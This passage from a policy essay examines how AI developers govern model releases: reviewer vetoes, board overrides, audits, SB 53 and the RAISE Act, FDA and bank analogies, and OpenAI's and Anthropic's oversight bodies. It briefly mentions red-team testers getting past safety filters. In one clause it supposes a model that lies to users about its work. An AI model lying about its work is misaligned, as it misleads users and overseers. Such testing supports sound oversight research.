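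Publication may make reviewers more reluctant to object, since each objection would embarrass their employer. Annual totals would be less embarrassing than a statement about each model. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative total is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, not the number of blocked releases.

Reviewers without a right to publish can still resign in protest, but they then lose the chance to object to later plans. In 2022, Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for taser-armed drones for schools. It had not consulted its AI ethics board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned, according to Schuett and colleagues. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but effectively ended the board.

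### An override by a higher body

A stronger rule gives safety reviewers a veto that only a higher body, such as a committee of directors, can override. The model stays unreleased until the committee acts, so the chief executive can no longer get it released by doing nothing. A company could add a minimum review period or let the committee approve the release with conditions.

The company also has to decide how many votes an override requires. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring directors to match the ethics board's majority. If that means at least the same share of votes, a board of nine directors would need eight votes to override a 6–1 vote against the release (86%), but only six to override a 4–3 vote (57%). An override then becomes harder when the reviewers agree. But reviewers who know the rule could agree privately to vote unanimously every time.

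*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build highly capable AI, would require a simple majority of the project's board for decisions it can reverse and a larger majority for those it may not be able to. If a company adopted this rule, publishing a model's weights would need the larger majority, while releasing a model that the company can switch off would need only a simple one.

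Under the same proposal, any worried employee could trigger a short halt, but extending it would require increasingly senior approval. To resume training, the technical teams would have to convince the board that the risk was tolerable. A tester who gets past the filter on Sunday night could therefore stop Monday's release without first reaching a director. Someone could abuse this power by calling halts repeatedly, so the company would have to limit repeat halts over the same evidence.

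Review by a higher body addresses the objection that reviewers see only risk, because the reviewer can concentrate on the filter while the directors consider what hospitals or other customers lose by waiting. If the reviewer's veto is final, nobody else can weigh the benefits of release. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against removing the objector altogether, citing the Catholic Church, which made saints faster than ever after it stripped the devil's advocate of his power in 1983. The faster pace shows that the office had slowed canonization, but not whether the candidates it held back deserved to be saints. Similarly, a company that counts only how many releases its reviewer delays cannot tell whether those delays were justified.

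A more serious objection is that rivals can proceed while a release is delayed. A written answer or a notice to the board takes hours, so the company loses little of its lead, but a disputed release could wait for weeks. The company can give its directors a deadline, say five working days, but must then decide what happens if they miss it. If the model is released by default, the chief executive has an incentive to send the directors more material than they can review before the deadline. If the hold continues, directors can block the release by avoiding a vote. A company could reasonably default to release for a model it can withdraw and to a continued hold for one it can't.

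A deadline does not help if the directors side with the reviewer and a less careful rival releases its own model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose addressing this problem with a contract between developers that lets outside supervisors stop certain training runs and releases. The stops would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so the first to sign would not be bound alone. But every developer could wait for the others to sign, and one that never signed could carry on as before.

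### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the reviewer

A veto could leave a company with a weaker safety reviewer than it had before, and nobody outside the company would see the difference. A chief executive who can ignore a reviewer's advice has little reason to care who gives it, but he has a strong reason to appoint someone lenient if the reviewer can hold up a release. This is a reason to take the appointment away from the chief executive. It applies to every rule described so far, because a compliant reviewer will seldom make a recommendation that the chief executive wants to reject.

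The simplest protection is to let non-executive directors appoint the reviewer, set the reviewer's pay and approve any dismissal. A single long term would also help, because a reviewer who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please anyone as the term ends. The company may then be stuck with a poor reviewer for years, but it could still allow dismissal for misconduct or neglect, though not for an unwelcome finding.

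Leadership can put pressure on a whole team through its budget. Meta funds the trust behind its Oversight Board several years in advance, according to Schuett and colleagues, so it cannot easily cut the budget after a decision it dislikes. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose that the supervisors inside each developer be paid from a fund shared by all participating developers. The person with the power to stop a release would not report to the chief executive. They cite NASA, where the teams that check safety-critical software have technical independence, separate managers and a separate budget.

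The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lacked that financial independence from Enron, which paid it millions of dollars, and it approved Enron's misleading accounts. But independent reviewers can also fail to act. Switzerland's financial regulator did not depend on Credit Suisse for its authority and had worried about the bank for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the regulator used many of its powers but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review those too.

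### Auditors who check whether the rules work

All these rules depend on people following them when a launch is close. Many companies divide this kind of checking into three "lines": the people who build and sell a product manage its risks, specialists such as safety reviewers advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies this model to AI, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for the auditors in particular.

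An internal auditor does not decide on releases, but in the example would check whether the chief executive wrote his answer before Monday and whether the board received it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list release gates and override controls among the things auditors could examine. They expect such audits to be cheaper than audits of the models, because auditors would rely mainly on interviews and documents. An auditor could compare the dates on the last ten recommendations, answers and releases in a few days.

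A company can have its documents in order while its safeguards fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but did not fix known security flaws before its 2017 breach. An auditor who confirms that the chief executive answered the reviewer still does not know whether the filter works.

Audits also come late. Gomez and colleagues report that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases after the fact. They suggest extra reviews when something goes wrong, such as a release without a required safety approval, but even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Auditors can therefore rarely prevent an override, though they can make executives more careful about the next one. Schuett adds that internal audit creates friction and that senior managers can capture it, so the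 board has to protect the auditors' jobs for the same reasons it has to protect the reviewer's.

### What experts supported in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, gives some evidence of how experts viewed these arrangements. The researchers invited 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023. Some questions were optional.

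| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish risk assessments, with reasons for accepting the remaining risk | 86.5% | 2.7% | 37 |
| Independent internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 5.9% | 51 |
| At least two people make critical decisions | 84.2% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 38 |

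None of the survey's 50 statements addressed whether a reviewer should be able to block a release. One respondent came closest, suggesting that developers should have controls to prevent any "single person or group" from deploying a system that the company's own governance process had found potentially harmful or illegal. The survey does not show how many other respondents would have agreed.

Respondents supported almost every practice in the survey, with average agreement of 85.2%. The figures in the table are therefore ordinary for this survey, and they don't show what experts would give up to get a particular rule. The researchers chose the sample for expertise and availability, and about half of the respondents worked at AI developers. Those respondents rated internal audit lower than the others did (1.12 versus 1.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but the researchers found no statistically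 significant difference between sectors on any single practice.

### What the law requires

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law does not specify what those practices should be. A company whose reviewer can only give advice can therefore comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

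New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe their governance "in detail" but does not require a reviewer with a veto either. It forbids a large developer to deploy a model in New York without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contacts, not whether anyone has judged the model safe.

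A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department also supervises banks, so its staff will be familiar with independent model validation, but it is too early to say whether the office will ask AI developers for anything similar.

According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign the code to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies choose how to organize this work. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary. It does not say whether those directors could refuse to offer a model in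 Europe that the parent company wanted to release.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Company describes its own practices | Company describes its own practices in detail | Company assigns responsibility for oversight and assurance |
| Reviewer who can block a release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
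| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

The code is voluntary, and the fines in the table are for breaches of the EU's AI Act. New York's penalties were originally to be ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

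### Legal protection for reviewers who object

SB 53 gives safety reviewers some job protection, which their employers may not provide. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most reviewers. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's main rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation.

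An employee can make the report to the state attorney general or to someone with authority over the employee. A reviewer who writes to the chief executive that the filter leaves a catastrophic risk may therefore have made a protected report just by doing the job. If the company dismisses the reviewer, the reviewer has to show that the warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the reviewer anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up.

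Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report such concerns, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This resembles automatic notice to the board, but quarterly reporting is too slow when a release is days away.

The protection applies only to catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It may not cover a reviewer who objects that a model lies to its users about its work. The law protects a reviewer who reports a danger but does not explicitly protect one who refuses to sign an approval, so a careful reviewer would put the reasons for refusing in writing.

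The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so reviewers in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law. The EU code lists protection from retaliation among its examples of a healthy risk culture.

### Can a published veto become enforceable?

A developer could turn a voluntary veto into a legal duty by writing it into the framework that SB 53 requires. If the framework requires the safety officer's written consent before deployment, and the chief executive deploys a model without it, the company has failed to comply with its framework, even if the model never harms anyone. The attorney general would only have to prove that the consent was missing, which is much easier than proving that a risk was unacceptable.

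The chief executive would also have trouble hiding the breach. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the steps it took to follow its framework, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. He would have to disclose the missing consent or risk a second violation. Any reviewer who reported the breach would have the protection described above.

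But the penalty is small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the law counts as a large developer, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not provide for an order to withdraw the model. The safety officer cannot enforce the veto in court. The RAISE Act will work much the same way from January, with a higher maximum for repeat violations.

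The company can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a chief executive might remove the veto, release the model the same day and publish the new text weeks later. A court might find it misleading to leave the old version online in the meantime. To make its veto last, a developer could require the board's consent to any change to the framework and let changes take effect only after publication.

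A veto's legal force also depends on which document contains it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's legal document is a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the joint approval in the company's voluntary policy does not automatically become a legal duty. OpenAI's legal document relies on Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If the duty to comply extends to that appendix, a chief executive who overrides the group is still following the framework.

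A company that breaks a firm rule in its safety framework is easier to sue than one that promised only to weigh the evidence. Under one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), deployment "must be restricted" if the company cannot achieve the necessary level of safeguards. The duty to comply with such rules therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep vetoes out of the framework.

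Lawmakers could reduce this incentive without requiring a veto. They could make every developer state in its framework who can stop a release, who can override that person and which body must be told about an override. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to publish much the same information voluntarily, in a document they call a governance map. A company could still say that nobody can stop its chief executive, but it would have to say so publicly and could be fined if that was false.

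## Whether advice can count as effective challenge

Safety reviewers' advice may regularly change what a developer releases, even if the developer admits that nobody can stop its chief executive. Bank supervisors' definition of effective challenge allows for this, because it requires influence and accepts several kinds of evidence for it. An advisory group could therefore be tested against that definition.

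### The case that advice is enough

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted as evidence of influence "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation changed models. A validator who only makes recommendations could produce such a pattern. They added that influence can be reflected in reporting lines, title, rank or designated responsibilities. A right to block models is one possible responsibility, but a senior head of validation who reports to the chief risk officer may have influence without it. The supervisors wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and an adviser can do both.

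They also judged independence by results, including what managers did about the problems reviewers raised. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partners makes it even easier to argue that advice can count as effective challenge, because it still requires reviewers to have influence but doesn't mention a power to block a model.

Suppose one company's reviewer can only give advice and objects to 12 releases in three years. Engineers repair the safeguards in nine cases, the company narrows access in two, and the chief executive overrides the remaining objection. A second company's reviewer has a final veto and has never objected to anything. The first reviewer's advice has led to appropriate changes. Unless the second company's models needed no changes, its reviewer fails the supervisors' definition despite having the strongest power on the scale, because that reviewer has not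 produced any.

### The case that it is not

The 2011 text also contains a stricter standard. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that challenge may fail without "the influence to ensure that actions are taken to address model issues." An adviser can persuade people to act but cannot ensure that they do. Read literally, though, this standard would also disqualify most bank validators, since a determined chief executive can usually get around them.

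A better objection is that the supervisors also wanted control staff to have authority to restrict models, and never relied on persuasion alone. Validators could be mere advisers because they advised control staff, who could act on the advice and had no wish to use the model themselves. At OpenAI, the advice goes to a chief executive who usually wants the release. The 2026 guidance no longer mentions an authority to restrict models, but the Federal Reserve still tells banks to watch for conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

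Advisers may also lack the incentive to object, especially if the decision-maker appoints them every year. The decision-maker then rejects hardly any recommendations, so the record looks excellent. A decision-maker who can also proceed without consulting the advisers can avoid the hardest objections by not asking for them, and those objections never enter the record.

Past influence may not last, either. A chief executive might accept 19 recommendations that each cause a delay of a day or two, then reject the twentieth because it would delay the company's most important launch by three months. A company can ignore advice without changing its rules. It can also abolish a veto, but that requires a rule change, which employees or directors may notice.

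Taken together, the bank texts support counting advice as effective challenge if the company has repeatedly changed its plans because of it, including when the change was expensive, and if the decision-maker could not avoid hearing it. The company has to prove this with a record, since its rules do not guarantee that advice will have any effect.

### What drug regulators do with advice

The best-documented example of a decision-maker that usually follows advice is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Its advisory committees took their current form under a 1972 law, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The members come from outside the agency. Most are medical and scientific experts, and some represent patients or industry. They examine the evidence at a meeting that the law generally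 requires to be public, and they usually vote, though the FDA may disregard the result.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. The agency went against its advisers 22% of the time. It was stricter than they had advised in 75% of these disagreements and more lenient in the rest. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided, but media coverage, public speakers and the advisers' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

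*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) found that the FDA was stricter than its advisory committees in 62 cases and more lenient in 21. Forty-eight of the 62 stricter decisions concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products, so many of its refusals turned out to be delays.

The pattern was different for products already on sale. At 27 of the meetings, advisers voted on a safety measure such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The FDA went against them in 13 cases (48%), compared with 70 of the other 349 (20%). In 12 of the 13, the FDA was more lenient than its advisers, in that it had not taken the recommended measure within a year. This may be because a new drug stays off the market if the FDA does nothing, whereas restricting an existing drug requires the agency to act. For the same reason, advice to withdraw a released model will probably meet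 more resistance at an AI developer than advice to delay a new one.

Later studies found similar rates of agreement. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement for 88 meetings about drugs. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found 88% for 298 votes on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021.

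An advisory committee's vote against a new drug is the closest parallel to a safety reviewer's objection. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA had still not approved 58 of 66 such drugs a year after the vote. By November 2022, it had approved a third of the drugs whose committees had not since changed their vote, often years later and perhaps on new evidence. The median time from vote to approval was 700 days for these approved drugs, compared with 74 days for approved drugs that the advisers had supported. At an AI developer that releases a major model about every 110 days, a 700-day delay would span about six releases.

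Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Advisers supported 69% of the new drugs, and the FDA approved 63% within a year. If the agency had approved that share without regard to the votes, it would have agreed with the advisers about 55% of the time. The actual rate was 86%, so the votes and the decisions were closely connected.

That connection does not prove that the advisers influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues note that the advisers may have persuaded the agency, predicted what it would do anyway, or served on committees that it organized to favor the decision it wanted. An AI developer's leadership and its advisers could come to agree in any of these ways too, and the leadership has more control over its advisers than the FDA does, because they are usually the developer's own employees.

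### When the decision-maker stops asking

The FDA went against its advisers in three of seven votes in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Twice it approved a drug that the committee had opposed. Seven votes are too few to show a change of attitude, because even if the true rate were still 16%, at least three disagreements in seven would occur about 9% of the time.

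The fall in the number of meetings is better evidence of change. Daval and colleagues counted 50 in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 the official then in charge of drug reviews said he wanted to stop holding meetings about individual drugs, which he considered redundant and too much work. The FDA went nine months without one, until April 30, 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. How often the FDA had followed its advisers before then did not show how easily it could do without them. OpenAI's leadership can similarly decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

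Advice to the FDA also has advantages that advice inside an AI developer lacks. When the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it, anyone could compare the vote with the decision, and the agency's reputation suffered. A chief executive who rejects a confidential recommendation runs less risk of reputational damage. The FDA's advisers are also outsiders, so the agency cannot end their careers for an unwelcome vote.

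The FDA also does not sell drugs. It holds a binding veto over the companies that do, and its committees advise it on using that veto. The counterpart at an AI developer would be a safety group that advises an independent board committee whose consent every release needs. The FDA's record is encouraging for that arrangement, but it is weak evidence about advice to a chief executive whose company profits from the release. When the FDA, which people blame for dangerous drugs, disagreed with its advisers, it was usually stricter than they were. A chief executive under pressure from customers and competitors may well be more lenient than the company's safety advisers.

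### Why a count of blocked releases proves little

Suppose an AI developer reports that its reviewers blocked none of its last 20 major releases. If they had a 14% chance of blocking each one, all 20 would still pass about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). By the usual 95% standard, an outsider therefore could not rule out any blocking rate from zero to about 14%. This calculation assumes that the releases are equally risky and independent. Real releases are neither, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

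More releases would narrow the range but leave a bigger problem. In each of these invented companies, reviewers examined 20 releases and blocked none:

| Reviewer | Objections | Fixed before release | Overridden | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignored | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the persuasive reviewer provides effective challenge. The number of objections and their results would distinguish that reviewer from the other two, but the number of releases without a block would not, however large.

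A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. If reviewers recommend releasing 18 of 20 models and the company releases all 20, the two sides agree 90% of the time, slightly more often than the FDA and its advisers. But the company has rejected both objections. An outsider should therefore look only at what the company did after reviewers objected.

Even then, the number of objections will be small. If leadership accepted all eight of the persuasive reviewer's objections, the true acceptance rate could still be as low as 69%, because at that rate eight acceptances in a row would occur about 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that leadership accepts at least 90% of objections, a company would need 29 acceptances in a row. This would take more than seven years at ten releases a year and the same rate of objection.

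Companies could get more data by counting smaller recommendations, such as an extra test or a stricter filter, but leadership can accept most of these with little delay or expense. If it accepts 38 of 40 recommendations and rejects the only two that would have delayed a launch by more than a week, the acceptance rate is 95%, even though reviewers had no influence when their advice would have caused a substantial delay. The record should therefore include how much time or money each recommendation would have required.

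### Evidence an outsider could ask for

A developer could let outsiders judge its advisory group by publishing a yearly summary that covers:

- how many recommendations the reviewers made before a decision, and how many leadership accepted, accepted in part or rejected
- what the company changed as a result, such as a filter or the list of customers with access, and how many days of delay this caused
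- how many releases leadership decided without the reviewers
- why leadership overrode a recommendation, and what happened afterwards
- how many reviewers left or lost their posts, and how many of them had recently objected

Much of this is ordinary record-keeping in banking. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that documentation helps a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions," and they kept the point in 2026. The 2011 guidance also assigned internal auditors to evaluate validators' objectivity, competence and standing. An AI developer could similarly let an auditor read the confidential files and confirm the published totals.

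A company's record of delays can miss some that its reviewers caused. A product team that expects objections may add two weeks to its schedule, make the repairs in that time and launch on the planned date, so the company records no delay. Reviewers could reduce this problem by recording how well the safeguards worked when they first saw them. If testers got past a filter in 9 of 60 attempts in the first round and 1 of 60 in the last, the improvement is visible regardless of the schedule.

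AI developers could track what happens after they reject a reviewer's recommendation. The supervisors' 2011 guidance advised banks to do the same when staff override a model, for example by lending to someone it rated a poor risk. It added that if overrides consistently improve on the model, the bank should probably revise it. Similarly, a developer whose overrides often end in incidents should listen to its reviewers more, but if the overrides turn out well, the reviewers may be too cautious.

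When disasters are rare, however, good results are weak evidence. If 1 in 20 of the releases that reviewers oppose would cause serious harm, a chief executive could override them ten times and still have about a 60% chance of seeing no harm. He might conclude that the reviewers worry too much. An auditor should therefore also check whether his reasons were correct, for instance whether as few people attacked the filter as he had predicted.

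Even a few departures can be informative. Suppose five reviewers raised serious objections last year and ten did not. If four of the five have since left, but only one of the ten, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. The company may not have punished anyone, since people whose objections fail may leave in frustration. Either way, the group has lost most of the members who were willing to object.

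### How OpenAI does on the test

Bank supervisors' criteria can be combined into three: incentives and independence, competence, and influence. The table applies them to the Safety Advisory Group.

| Criterion | On paper | Shown by the record | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives and independence | Weak: leadership appoints the members and chair, and members serve one-year terms | No public evidence about members who objected | Whether an objection has ever affected reappointment or pay |
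| Competence | Mostly met: leaders from several departments, who can request further studies and outside opinions | Some evidence: the group assessed a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss | Whether it had enough time and evidence to judge GPT-6 Astra |
| Influence | Partly met: the group makes findings and recommendations, but leadership can reject them or decide alone | No known case in which its advice changed a release | How many recommendations leadership accepted, rejected or did not wait for |

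OpenAI did make expensive changes in August 2026. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs. Under the 2011 guidance, such changes count as evidence of influence only if they resulted from a review. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence of Astra's cyber skills as reasons for the changes. The staff who tested Astra deserve credit for the evidence about its skills. But the breach was an accident, and OpenAI's response to it doesn't show that the company would act on a warning before an accident happened.

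The board's Safety and Security Committee has a better record, because its chair has testified to two formal requests for a delay and said that he met no pushback. But two successes are weak evidence of a pattern, since management would agree twice in a row about 5% of the time even if its true rate of agreement were only 22%. The committee can also halt a release, so management may have agreed because it expected to lose a dispute. The two delays therefore show little about what advice can achieve without that power.

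An outsider can't conclude from the public evidence that the advisory group provides effective challenge, and the right to decide without the group is a good reason to doubt that it reliably does. OpenAI could remove some of this doubt quickly, because it already keeps a record of the group's reasoning and should be able to compile much of the yearly summary from it.

### How Anthropic does on the test

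At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions together with the chief executive, so the officer resembles a bank's model approver more than its validator. The challenge has to come instead from the employees who criticize a draft Risk Report and the external reviewers who comment on the finished one. The table covers them as well as the officer.

| Criterion | On paper | Shown by the record | Unknown |
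|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives and independence | Mixed: external reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, but no special rule protects the officer from dismissal | METR publicly disputed part of a Risk Report | Who could remove the officer, and how the officer's pay is set |
| Competence | Met for external reviewers, who need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities; no stated qualifications for the officer | METR calculated a figure from the private report that cast doubt on the public version | How thorough the internal criticism is |
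| Influence | Officer: mostly met, through shared approval. Employees and external reviewers: advice only | Anthropic changed a disputed finding five days after METR's review, for reasons that are unclear | Whether the officer has ever withheld approval, and how often criticism has changed a report or a release |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a demanding standard for external reviewers' incentives. It bars financial interests and close personal ties, and says reviewers should have reasons to be candid and should not depend entirely on work with Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.

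METR's review of Anthropic's progress toward automated AI research is the most promising public evidence of influence at either company. But a bank examiner would want evidence that the review caused Anthropic to change its finding. Anthropic could settle this by publishing what it had concluded before it received METR's comments. The change also concerned the classification of Anthropic's models, and nobody has shown that it delayed or restricted a release.

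The policy could make later cases easier to judge. External reviewers must recommend ways to reduce risk, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards in its next Risk Report. A reader could compare the two documents and count the recommendations Anthropic adopted. The policy does not require Anthropic to explain why it rejected the others, so the reader would have to guess at part of the count.

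Former employees can provide another check. Anthropic has promised not to impose agreements that discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly, so an officer or tester who resigned over a release could explain why, within the limits of confidentiality. Silence would still be ambiguous, because former employees who own shares in the company may have a financial reason not to criticize it.

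Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were good. But the outside reviewer could easily count how often the officer refused approval or attached conditions, and how often a draft changed after employees criticized it. If Anthropic published those numbers, outsiders would know more about its internal reviewers' influence than they now know about any other developer's.
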